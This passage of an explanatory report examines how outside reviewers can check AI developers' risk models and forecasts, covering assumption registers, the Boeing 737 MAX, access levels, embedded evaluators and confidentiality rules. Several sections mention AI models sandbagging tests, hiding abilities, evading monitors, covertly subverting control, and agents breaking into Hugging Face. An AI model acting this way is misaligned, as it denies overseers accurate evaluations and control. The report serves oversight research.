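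The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, which seems right given a tenfold disagreement on the only scenario that anyone could check. Publishing the numbers was still useful because critics can now identify which ones are wrong. Murray and colleagues add in their methodology paper that numerical predictions can be publicly proven wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its makers know they have to revise it. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is much harder to refute.

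### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Developers often argue more simply that an AI model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, examined what has to be true for that argument to work. They wrote from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and their list includes four main kinds of assumption:

- **Complete threat coverage.** The developer has thought of every important way in which the AI model could cause harm.
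- **Tests that stand for real tasks.** An AI model that fails the test could not do the dangerous thing itself. This is false if there is another way to do the dangerous thing that doesn't need the skill tested.
- **Full elicitation.** Testers have brought out everything the AI model can do. They may fail because they don't know the best techniques or because the AI model deliberately performs badly.
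- **Forecasting.** For future AI models, developers look for weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This only works if the weaker abilities really do come first, if the gap is long enough for someone to notice them, and if the developer tracks everything that improves its AI models and can forecast the result.

In the worked case, the claim that AI triples the chance of success depends on the tests and the elicitation. If testers missed a technique that attackers later find, the true figure could be higher.

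Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulation require developers to publish a list of such assumptions with a justification for each, leaving out anything that would give attackers new ideas. Outside experts would judge the justifications. Development would have to stop if tests showed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that nobody can yet justify many of these assumptions. They are more hopeful about misuse by people. For example, testers could justify a claim of full elicitation by working with a version of the AI model that has no safety training and that they can retrain, while the public gets only monitored access. For an AI model that causes harm on its own initiative, they see no clear way to justify the same claim, because testers would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and it might hide some of them. They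 also see no way to predict the gap between warning signs and dangerous abilities. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that predicting an AI model's abilities before training it was like "a fun guessing game".

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not even list misuse scenarios systematically. A developer without such a list can hardly show that it has considered all the relevant scenarios.

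If a government enforced the proposal strictly today, it would probably halt the development of the most capable AI models. Barnett and Thiergart seem willing to accept that, but others will not. A developer that faces a halt for every weak justification also has a strong incentive to declare fewer assumptions or to defend them with more confidence than it has. Declared assumptions are still worth having without the threat of a halt. A reviewer who works by agreement with the developer can't stop development, but "we assume this and cannot justify it" is one of the most useful answers the reviewer could get.

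### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. The safety analysis relied on an assumption about how pilots would react, and the regulator did not know about evidence against that assumption.

The aircraft's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If a faulty sensor kept giving a high reading, the software pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

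*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reviewed Boeing's analysis of what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately act to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. It therefore rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the safety requirements were. For failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows fewer than one per billion flight hours.

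Boeing checked the rating with pilots in a simulator. The engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have, but they did not simulate the broken sensor that might set MCAS off. In the accidents, the broken sensor also made the captain's control column shake and triggered airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots faced several alarms at once instead of the single problem tested in the simulator.

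Boeing also had a test result that contradicted the assumption in federal guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the outcome "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). No rule required Boeing to report the test to the FAA, and it did not.

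The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees called "authorized representatives", who were supposed to represent the FAA when they checked whether a design met its requirements. Four of them knew about the 10-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One representative agreed to the plan. In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. In a company survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure".

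In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Boeing retested the hazard in the simulator and kept its rating. Within hours of the managers' approval, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The safety analysis now relied on pilots to correct a system that most of them did not know existed.

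On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots repeatedly countered it but did not fully correct the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. A different crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft a day earlier, after a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised what to do. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off power to the stabiliser, as the emergency procedure required, but the aircraft was still out of balance. The flight data suggest that the power later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

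The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms might affect pilots. It also criticised the FAA, whose guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond correctly without telling them how to account for such alarms. Its seven recommendations included asking the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to make those methods part of certification. The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, went further and blamed Boeing for concealment and the FAA for delegating too much. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that the regulations were at fault if a compliant aircraft model could have two crashes in five months.

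Boeing's fix made the aircraft less dependent on the assumption. Shepardson (2019) reported for Reuters that the revised MCAS takes readings from both sensors and cannot operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It can also activate only once unless the problem has completely cleared.

A list of declared assumptions would probably not have prevented the crashes by itself, because the FAA already knew and accepted the assumption about quick reactions but lacked the test result that contradicted it. An AI developer's risk model may similarly assume that staff will respond to a misuse alarm within minutes, or that attackers will give up after a few refusals. A reviewer should ask for every test of such an assumption, including those it failed, and a list of the real conditions that the tests left out.

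### An assumption register

A developer could record all this in an assumption register, a table with one row for each premise on which the result depends. For the worked case, with its limit of 0.01 added successes a year, the register might look like this:

| Statement | Evidence for and against | Owner | Effect on the result if wrong | Date of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers make 20 attempts a year, with or without AI | Police records; no data on whether AI attracts newcomers | Head of threat intelligence | At 25 attempts, the added risk reaches the limit | 1 March 2027 |
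| Without AI, 0.1% of attempts succeed | Expert estimates from 0.02% to 0.5% | Head of threat intelligence | At 0.25%, the added risk reaches the limit | 1 June 2027 |
| AI triples the chance of success | Trial with volunteers, using an older AI model | Head of capability testing | At a sixfold increase, the added risk reaches the limit | 15 January 2027 |
| Safeguards stop 90% of the help | Two-week test by outside specialists; one got through repeatedly | Head of safeguards | Below 75%, the added risk breaks the limit | 15 January 2027 |
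| Attackers have no other way to use the AI model for this harm | One workshop with specialists | Chief risk officer | Unknown, but the true risk would be higher | 1 February 2027 |

A reviewer with limited time can use the column on effects to decide where to look. In this register, the baseline deserves attention because the experts' range includes values on both sides of the limit. The historical record isn't enough to determine which side is right, since ten years without a successful attack would have a probability of about 82% if the true rate were 0.1% and 61% if it were 0.25%.

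Each row changes only one number, which can make a risk model look less sensitive to errors than it is. If safeguards stop 80% of the help instead of 90%, the added risk is 0.008. If AI quadruples the chance of success instead of tripling it, the added risk is 0.006. Both figures are within the limit, but if both errors occur together, the added risk is 0.012, which exceeds it. The reviewer should ask for the calculation as a spreadsheet or code and try several plausible errors at once.

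The owner should be someone who can answer questions and has the authority to change the number. At Boeing, people raised doubts about MCAS internally and did not get an adequate response. A register would at least have shown who was responsible for responding.

The review dates should come before a developer starts using a new AI model internally, because waiting for the public release would leave a period of unreviewed use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The paper is a guide to writing the reports on internal use that California, New York and the European Union require. It recommends that developers give regulators most of the information about threats from their own staff in confidence. A developer could do the same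 with its register, giving reviewers the complete rows and publishing only the statements and their effects. The public would then know that the promise depends on safeguards stopping at least 75% of the help, even if the evidence for the 90% stayed private.

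## Choosing how deep the access goes

Someone has to check private figures, such as the 90% for safeguards in the example register, and how much access they need depends on how the figure could be wrong.

### Forms of access

The shallowest form of access is a redacted report, which is usually what the public gets. A careful reader can spot a gap in the reasoning, such as a risk model with no estimate of how often attackers try, or a contradiction between this year's report and last year's. The reader can't examine premises that were redacted or never written down. The developer only has to redact the report, and a reviewer can finish in days.

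Reviewers can learn more if they read the unredacted report and send written questions. For its first review of the automated-research section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Internal reviews are especially useful because colleagues tend to know where an argument is weak. For the 90% figure, a reviewer could ask whether the testers gave up after one refusal. Answering might take staff a few days, or longer if lawyers check every reply. But reviewers have to take the answers on trust, and they learn mostly about things they thought to ask. Even a broad question, such as whether any test has contradicted the assumption, helps only if the person answering knows of such a test and is willing to mention it.

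Staff interviews can reveal unwritten assumptions, such as why a team rejected a less convenient curve. They can also show whether people follow the written policy. An engineer might mention that one tester got past the safeguards in an afternoon. Interviews take up the developer's staff time and carry the risk of an unguarded remark, and the reviewer needs enough expertise to follow up a vague answer. People also forget things, and they are more careful when a manager is listening. If the developer picks the interviewees, the reviewer may never meet the staff who have doubts.

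A data room is a physical room or secure website where reviewers can read documents without taking copies. For a forecast, it could hold every earlier version, so that reviewers can see whether the assumptions changed just after an awkward result. For a risk model, it could hold test logs and the minutes of the decision to release. The developer has to find and sort these documents, and the reviewers have to read them. Three outside researchers who investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Reviewers also can't see a document that the developer left out of the data room, though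 asking for a list of everything withheld partly addresses this.

With queries run on request, the reviewer writes a calculation and the developer's staff run it on data the reviewer never sees. For example, staff could refit a forecast's curve with a higher floor, or count how many harmful requests succeeded within ten attempts. This is a good way to test numerical assumptions while revealing very little. Each query takes an engineer's time, and rerunning a test on an old AI model also takes computing power. The reviewer has to specify the calculation exactly and can't be sure that the data are complete or that staff ran the calculation as requested. A few queries with known answers would catch some mistakes.

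Only an embedded post, in which the reviewer works inside the company, gives the reviewer much chance of coming across an assumption nobody thought to mention. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of the final version of an AI model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models secretly pursue goals of their own, added that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

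When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, METR (2026) also noted that if later AI models misbehave much less, they may have either improved or learned to evade the monitors. METR thinks nobody can tell which without deep access to internal systems.

An embedded post can be short. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both efforts revealed new vulnerabilities. Many risk models include the premise that "our monitors would catch it", so this was a lot of information for three weeks' work.

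A longer post requires the developer to provide equipment and supervision, and it increases the risk of leaks. The reviewing organisation loses some of its best people for months. It may also lose some independence, since people who share an office with a team may come to see its problems the way the team does. A determined company could still hide things from the reviewers.

### Published scales of access

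Reviewers and developers can use one of several published scales to agree on a depth of access, but most were designed for testing AI models.

The broadest comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, who grade how much confidence an audit deserves. They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Length | Main access | What it would probably miss | Rough cost |
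|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the AI model; a little internal information about it and related decisions | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some view of the AI model's workings; safety cases, decision records, computing records and interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
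| AAL-3 | Years | All AI models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A safety case is like a risk report, but argues specifically that a system is safe enough. At AAL-1, auditors would rely heavily on what the company told them. At AAL-2, they would verify most or all of the safety case and base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable, recommended AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers, and judged the top two levels not yet feasible. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

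*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for the narrower job of finding out what an AI model can do. AL1 is "black-box" access, in which testers send requests and read the output, including the AI model's written reasoning, and can use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. AL2 is "grey-box" access, which also lets testers see the probabilities the AI model assigned to each token and retrain it on their own data. AL3 is "white-box" access, which gives testers a full view of the calculations inside the AI model, along with the developer's complete internal test reports.

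Every level allows at least 20 working days, whereas outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 without much security risk.

Both scales grade what reviewers receive. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) instead rate the risks to the developer in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, with support from Google, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Their matrix pairs types of access with dangers such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks, and rates most pairs as low, medium or high risk. The ratings are expert judgements, which the team calls indicative.

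The riskiest kind of access is permission to change an AI model's internals. Access to test data and results is among the least risky overall, and is rated high-risk only for accidental exposure. This category includes threat models, which describe who might do harm and how, so the ratings suggest that a developer can show a risk model to a careful reviewer at fairly low risk. Yet in another table, Hurel and colleagues place threat models in the deepest access level, along with the AI model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy). A developer could use that table to refuse its risk model to anyone it wouldn't trust with the weights. Reviewers should therefore negotiate access to the risk model separately from access to the weights.

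For forecasts and risk models, the assurance levels are the most useful of the three. They cover internal risk assessments and decision records, with substantial access to both from AAL-2. Charnock and colleagues cover the AI model and information about it, including test results that a risk model might use, but not managers' decisions. The RUSI matrix includes threat models but no decision records. None of the three lists capability forecasts among the materials to share, although the computing records at AAL-2 would help a reviewer check one. Even a tester who reached AL3 and knew an AI model thoroughly would have no agreed right to ask what the developer expects its successor to do.

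### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

Anthropic gives outside reviewers three tiers of access, and METR has the deepest. First-tier reviewers carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is now in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier reviewers get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Third-tier reviewers have similar publication rights and also get employee-like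 access. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, and compares the arrangement to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits. Customer data matter little for a forecast, but the other two exclusions could matter a lot. A forecast may depend on improvements in architecture, and privilege could keep the most worrying risk estimates from reviewers if managers discuss them with lawyers. A reviewer working in the building on a company laptop can therefore still be unable to check some inputs to a forecast, as METR was with the division of computing power in the 11-week study.

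### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. All four examine alignment, which is whether AI models behave as their developers intend, or the safeguards around it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described the tasks, and Mother Jones many of the limits:

| Reviewer | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether AI models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
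| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | "Agreed access", with a narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only AI models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of AI models during training, partly to help fix faults | "Deep access"; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

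Apollo's agreement is the most detailed and the most relevant to risk models. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out four questions about "subversion", meaning attempts by an AI model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. The questions are whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens while OpenAI uses AI models internally, and whether anyone would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

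A risk model for an AI that causes harm on its own initiative needs an answer to each of these questions, so Apollo is in effect checking four of the risk model's assumptions. For this, it gets selected unreleased AI models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, and behaviour that the monitors flagged. None of the four organisations is tasked with checking a capability forecast.

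On 12 September, after Anthropic had pledged to embed outside evaluators with employee-level access, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of organisations and saw value in the work, but concluded that the terms of the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which he finds plausible, but did not mention the pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported that many AI researchers had the same complaint.

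OpenAI describes *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as a pilot, says reviewers receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and expects further embedded work. That is a fair description of a first step, but the access falls short of an employee's. METR's standard, from October, was access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have. An employee can usually ask whoever knows the answer to a question, while Apollo can speak only to people OpenAI has selected. Even Apollo, which argued in September that meaningful testing requires employee-equivalent access, called its agreement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

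### An experiment on access to AI models

Arguments about depth usually assume that more access produces better audits. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor for each audit task. They varied how much of the audited AI model the probe could see, how many queries it got, and the probe's size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

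The probe's access ranged from the AI model's answer alone, to the numerical scores behind the answer, to the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between an AI model's average predictions for two groups. The team trained 1,650 small AI models with gaps of various sizes. Extra queries reduced the error in the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing more of the AI model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them.

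In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries by reporting the AI model's response to a different input. The team measured how well the probe separated honest from manipulated responses using AUROC, a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 1,500 small AI models, a probe that had access only to the final prediction stayed at about 0.50, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

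The third task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. It reached 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

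These scores were for the kind of lie the team had trained the probe on, in which the AI model was instructed to deceive. On other kinds, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and for some kinds more access made the probe worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned details specific to its training examples. Similarly, an auditor with deep access to an AI model could be very good at finding familiar kinds of problems but miss new ones.

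Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes trade one resource for another. Charnock and colleagues had argued that the different aspects of access don't appear to substitute for each other, because, for example, a hidden backdoor is very hard to find without seeing an AI model's internals. Both can be right, depending on the task. More queries largely made up for missing access in the fairness audit, but they didn't help against manipulation when the probe had access only to predictions.

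The experiment tested access to AI models, not to capability forecasts or risk models, so it doesn't measure how much a reviewer gains from an interview or an unredacted report. Goyal and colleagues say researchers could extend their method to internal documents, logs and the length of an audit. They also mention an "auditing game" in which a team with an AI model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Someone could run the same game with a forecast by planting a false assumption in it and giving several teams different depths of access. This would be much cheaper than a real embedded review and would replace some of the guesswork about which form of access is worth granting.

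### Matching depth to the claim

Until then, a reasonable rule is to start with the claim and work out what evidence would prove it wrong. The reviewer should then ask for the shallowest access that lets them see this evidence without relying on the developer to select it.

| Claim | What would prove it wrong | Access to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Our next AI model will stay below the danger level until spring | An earlier date with another plausible floor or starting point | The raw data, or queries run on request |
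| Safeguards stop 90% of the help | Attackers who succeed by trying repeatedly | Many queries to the AI model, and the original test logs |
| Managers followed the release policy | A record of an exception, or a witness to one | A data room, and interviews with staff the reviewer chooses |
| No internal test contradicts this assumption | One such test, anywhere in the company | An embedded post with the right to search |

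Claims that something does not exist need the deepest access, because the evidence against them could be anywhere. A developer that wants to avoid an embedded review could make a narrower claim, for example that no test in a named set of logs contradicts the assumption. A reviewer could check that claim in a data room.

When a developer refuses to give access as deep as the review needs, the reviewer should limit the conclusion to what they could check. "We reproduced the calculation but could not check whether the data were complete" is a useful finding, and the next reviewer can use it to decide what to ask for.

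## Protecting secrets and hazardous details during a review

Developers use the word "confidential" both for material whose leak would cost them money, such as a release date, and for material whose leak could get somebody killed, such as a way to bypass a model's safeguards. If the reviewer sorts the material by the harm a leak would do, the two sides can agree on how to protect each kind, and the developer has less excuse for withholding everything.

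| Material | Example | Harm if it leaks | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Release dates, costs, spending plans | Rivals take the developer's customers | Reviewers with no role at a rival; ranges instead of exact figures |
| Methods that would speed up rivals | A more efficient way to train | Other developers advance faster, and nobody can undo it | Very few readers, on the developer's premises, with no copies |
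| Details useful to attackers | A way past the safeguards; a step in making a weapon | People outside the company get hurt | Vetted specialists and offline computers |
| Personal data | Users' conversations in records of misuse | Users who never agreed to a review lose their privacy | Totals, or samples without names |
| Legally privileged papers | A lawyer's advice about a risk estimate | Opponents in court may get to read the advice | A list of withheld papers, and the same facts from other documents |

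Some of these secrets need protection only for a limited time. A release date is harmless after the release, and details of a security flaw usually are once the company has fixed it, but instructions for a weapon stay dangerous. A confidentiality agreement should therefore set an end date for information that is expected to become harmless.

Reviewers rarely need personal data in its original form. A court protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, a copyright case over AI training, required OpenAI to try to anonymise two samples of user conversations, each with five million rows, before anyone used them. Someone checking a risk model often needs much less, such as the number of accounts the developer banned for seeking help with hacking.

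In the United States, a company that shows its lawyer's advice to an outside reviewer generally risks losing privilege, the right to keep that advice out of court, even if the reviewer has signed a confidentiality agreement. But privilege doesn't cover the facts discussed with the lawyer, so if a manager told a lawyer that safeguards blocked only 50% of a model's harmful help, the reviewer can still ask for the test results.

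One passage can also belong to several classes. A person with knowledge of developers' past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a forecast may depend on a planned gain in training efficiency that could speed up rivals if they learned of it. The reviewer should ask the developer to classify passages instead of whole documents, so that one secret paragraph doesn't restrict access to the rest of the document.

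### Rules for people, rooms and notes

The most detailed public rules for inspecting an AI developer's secrets come from a lawsuit. Authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books, and in February 2025 the two sides agreed on how the authors' lawyers and experts would examine training data and source code. They set out the rules in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025), which they filed for a judge to sign:

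1. Every inspector signs a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic receives the inspectors' names at least three days before their first visit.
2. Inspectors show photo identification and sign a log when they enter and leave. Phones, cameras, laptops and drives stay outside.
3. They work in a secure room on a computer with no internet connection. It holds a directory of the data and basic analysis software, and they can ask for more software five days ahead.
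4. They can take notes by hand or on a computer that Anthropic provides. The notes may record which files exist but may not copy the data. Inspectors take their notes away each day, and Anthropic's lawyers should not read them.
5. Anthropic may watch, but only from outside the room and only to prevent copying or recording.
6. Inspectors who need an extract save it in a special folder. Anthropic has five business days to hand it over or object, and a court settles any dispute that remains.

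OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement at its San Francisco office, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). A federal magistrate judge adopted the arrangement, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

These inspectors worked for people who were suing the companies. A developer that can let them in should be able to let in a reviewer it has chosen itself. The big difference is that a judge enforces the court's rules. In a voluntary review, the developer would decide every dispute over an extract unless both sides had named a neutral person beforehand. The ban on copying data into notes would also need an exception for forecasts, because a reviewer can't refit a curve from memory. One solution is to let the reviewer keep the numbers in a working file on the developer's computer.

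Embedded reviewers are harder to control because they move around the company and talk to people. In October 2026, Reuters reported that developers feared these reviewers might take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff observe reviewers at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Constant observation would probably do more harm than good, because it would make employees more guarded. The court filing has a better rule, which lets the observer watch only for copying, from outside the room. Barring individuals from working for two developers at once is reasonable, but few organisations can do this work, so barring whole organisations would leave almost nobody able to compare developers. By November METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any ban the companies adopted evidently did not cover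 whole organisations. An organisation can assign different people to each developer and stop them from sharing what they learn.

### The reviewer's own security

METR already separates its staff in this way. METR (2026) described a policy with six levels of confidentiality. Staff put the level at the start of each document's or chat channel's name. Only researchers evaluating an unreleased AI model can generate or read its outputs. They refer to it by a random codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call its developer the "playful-panda lab". Most services accept logins only from approved devices.

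Many of the rules concern conversation. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interrogations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes giving calendar events revealing titles that appear on a screen outside the meeting room, and betting on prediction markets where staff may have inside knowledge. Staff also shouldn't confirm that METR *lacks* access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have access to.

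METR's staff may use only public information when commenting on developers. Outside official communications, they should also avoid blanket statements, such as that no developer has anything close to a certain ability. This caution prevents accidental leaks, but it also makes it harder for some of the best-informed outsiders to correct false impressions among the public.

Two incidents later in the year showed how such rules can fail. METR (2026) disclosed the first in August. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the AI-written software turned off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key to METR's account with an AI developer, and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first, partly because its own evaluations use so much computing power. Internal barriers limited the damage,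 since the key worked only for public AI models and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive.

In May, attackers probed METR's systems, possibly seeking access to the most capable AI models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was meant to hold only results from non-sensitive AI models, but someone had mistakenly added some sensitive data. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes the attackers never exploited it, and has since hired a security lead and moved its public services to separate systems.

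Developers therefore have reason to worry about the information reviewers take away. METR's top class of sensitive data includes AI architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. A reviewer can't lose such documents from a server if they never leave the developer's computers. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving reviewers only the access and data they need, and only for a limited time. They also say that security concerns should not hinder evaluations critical to safety.

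### Clean teams in mergers

Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem. Each needs to see the other's costs, prices and plans, but they remain competitors until the deal closes, and it may fall through. Vedova, Clopper and Edwards (2018) explained how to handle this in *Avoiding antitrust pitfalls during pre-merger negotiations and due diligence*, written for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law. They described a hair-transplant company whose chief executive had repeatedly exchanged details of future products, price floors and discounts with the head of the other merging firm. The FTC did not challenge the merger but charged the company over the exchange.

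The usual solution is a clean team of outside consultants or selected employees, none of whom may be responsible for pricing, competitive planning or strategy. The team studies both companies' figures and gives managers only the conclusions they need, such as how much the merger would save. Guidance on JD Supra, a site for legal commentary, adds that in any report to other staff, the sensitive figures should be combined and their sources hidden, and the report should go through a lawyer first. Vedova and colleagues also advise sharing less at the start, when there may be many bidders, and more as their number falls. Bidders then have to destroy the confidential documents as their agreements require, including their own analyses under some agreements.

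European competition investigations sometimes use a stricter version, which the European Commission's *Data rooms and confidentiality rings* calls an exceptional tool. An accused company has a right to see the evidence against it, which may include its rivals' secrets. According to Mondaq, only the company's outside lawyers and economists may normally enter the data room. They can't leave with copies or notes, and can give their client only a report that officials have checked for confidential information.

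A clean team could read the forecasts of four AI developers and tell a legislator that three expect to reach a dangerous capability within a year. The legislator would learn more than any one company could tell them, and no company would see another's forecast.

With so few developers, though, even a summary can reveal individual forecasts. If the team reports that two developers expect to reach a limit in eight months on average, a developer that expects to take six can work out that its rival expects to take ten. A count is safer, but if three of the four developers expect the dangerous ability within a year, the fourth learns that all its rivals do. The team should decide how to report the figures before it sees them, and sometimes it should give only a broad range.

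### Reading rooms for chemical accidents

Clean teams keep the raw material from the public, but the United States found a way to let anyone read hazardous information without putting it all online. The Clean Air Act requires plants that handle large quantities of extremely dangerous chemicals to write risk management plans. Each plan includes an "off-site consequence analysis", which estimates how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people live within range. More than 15,000 plants had to comply, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designed an electronic form so it could publish the plans online.

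The FBI objected to uncontrolled release of chemical plants' worst-case scenarios. Robert Burnham, its head of domestic terrorism, told Congress in *Potential Effects of Electronic Dissemination of Chemical "Worst Case Scenarios" Data* (Burnham, 1999) that this would give terrorists a tool for choosing targets. He also said the bureau supported the public's right to know and accepted that disclosure encourages plants to reduce their risks. A House hearing that year was subtitled "A Roadmap for Terrorists". The EPA left the worst-case sections off its website, but anyone could still have requested the whole database in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it.

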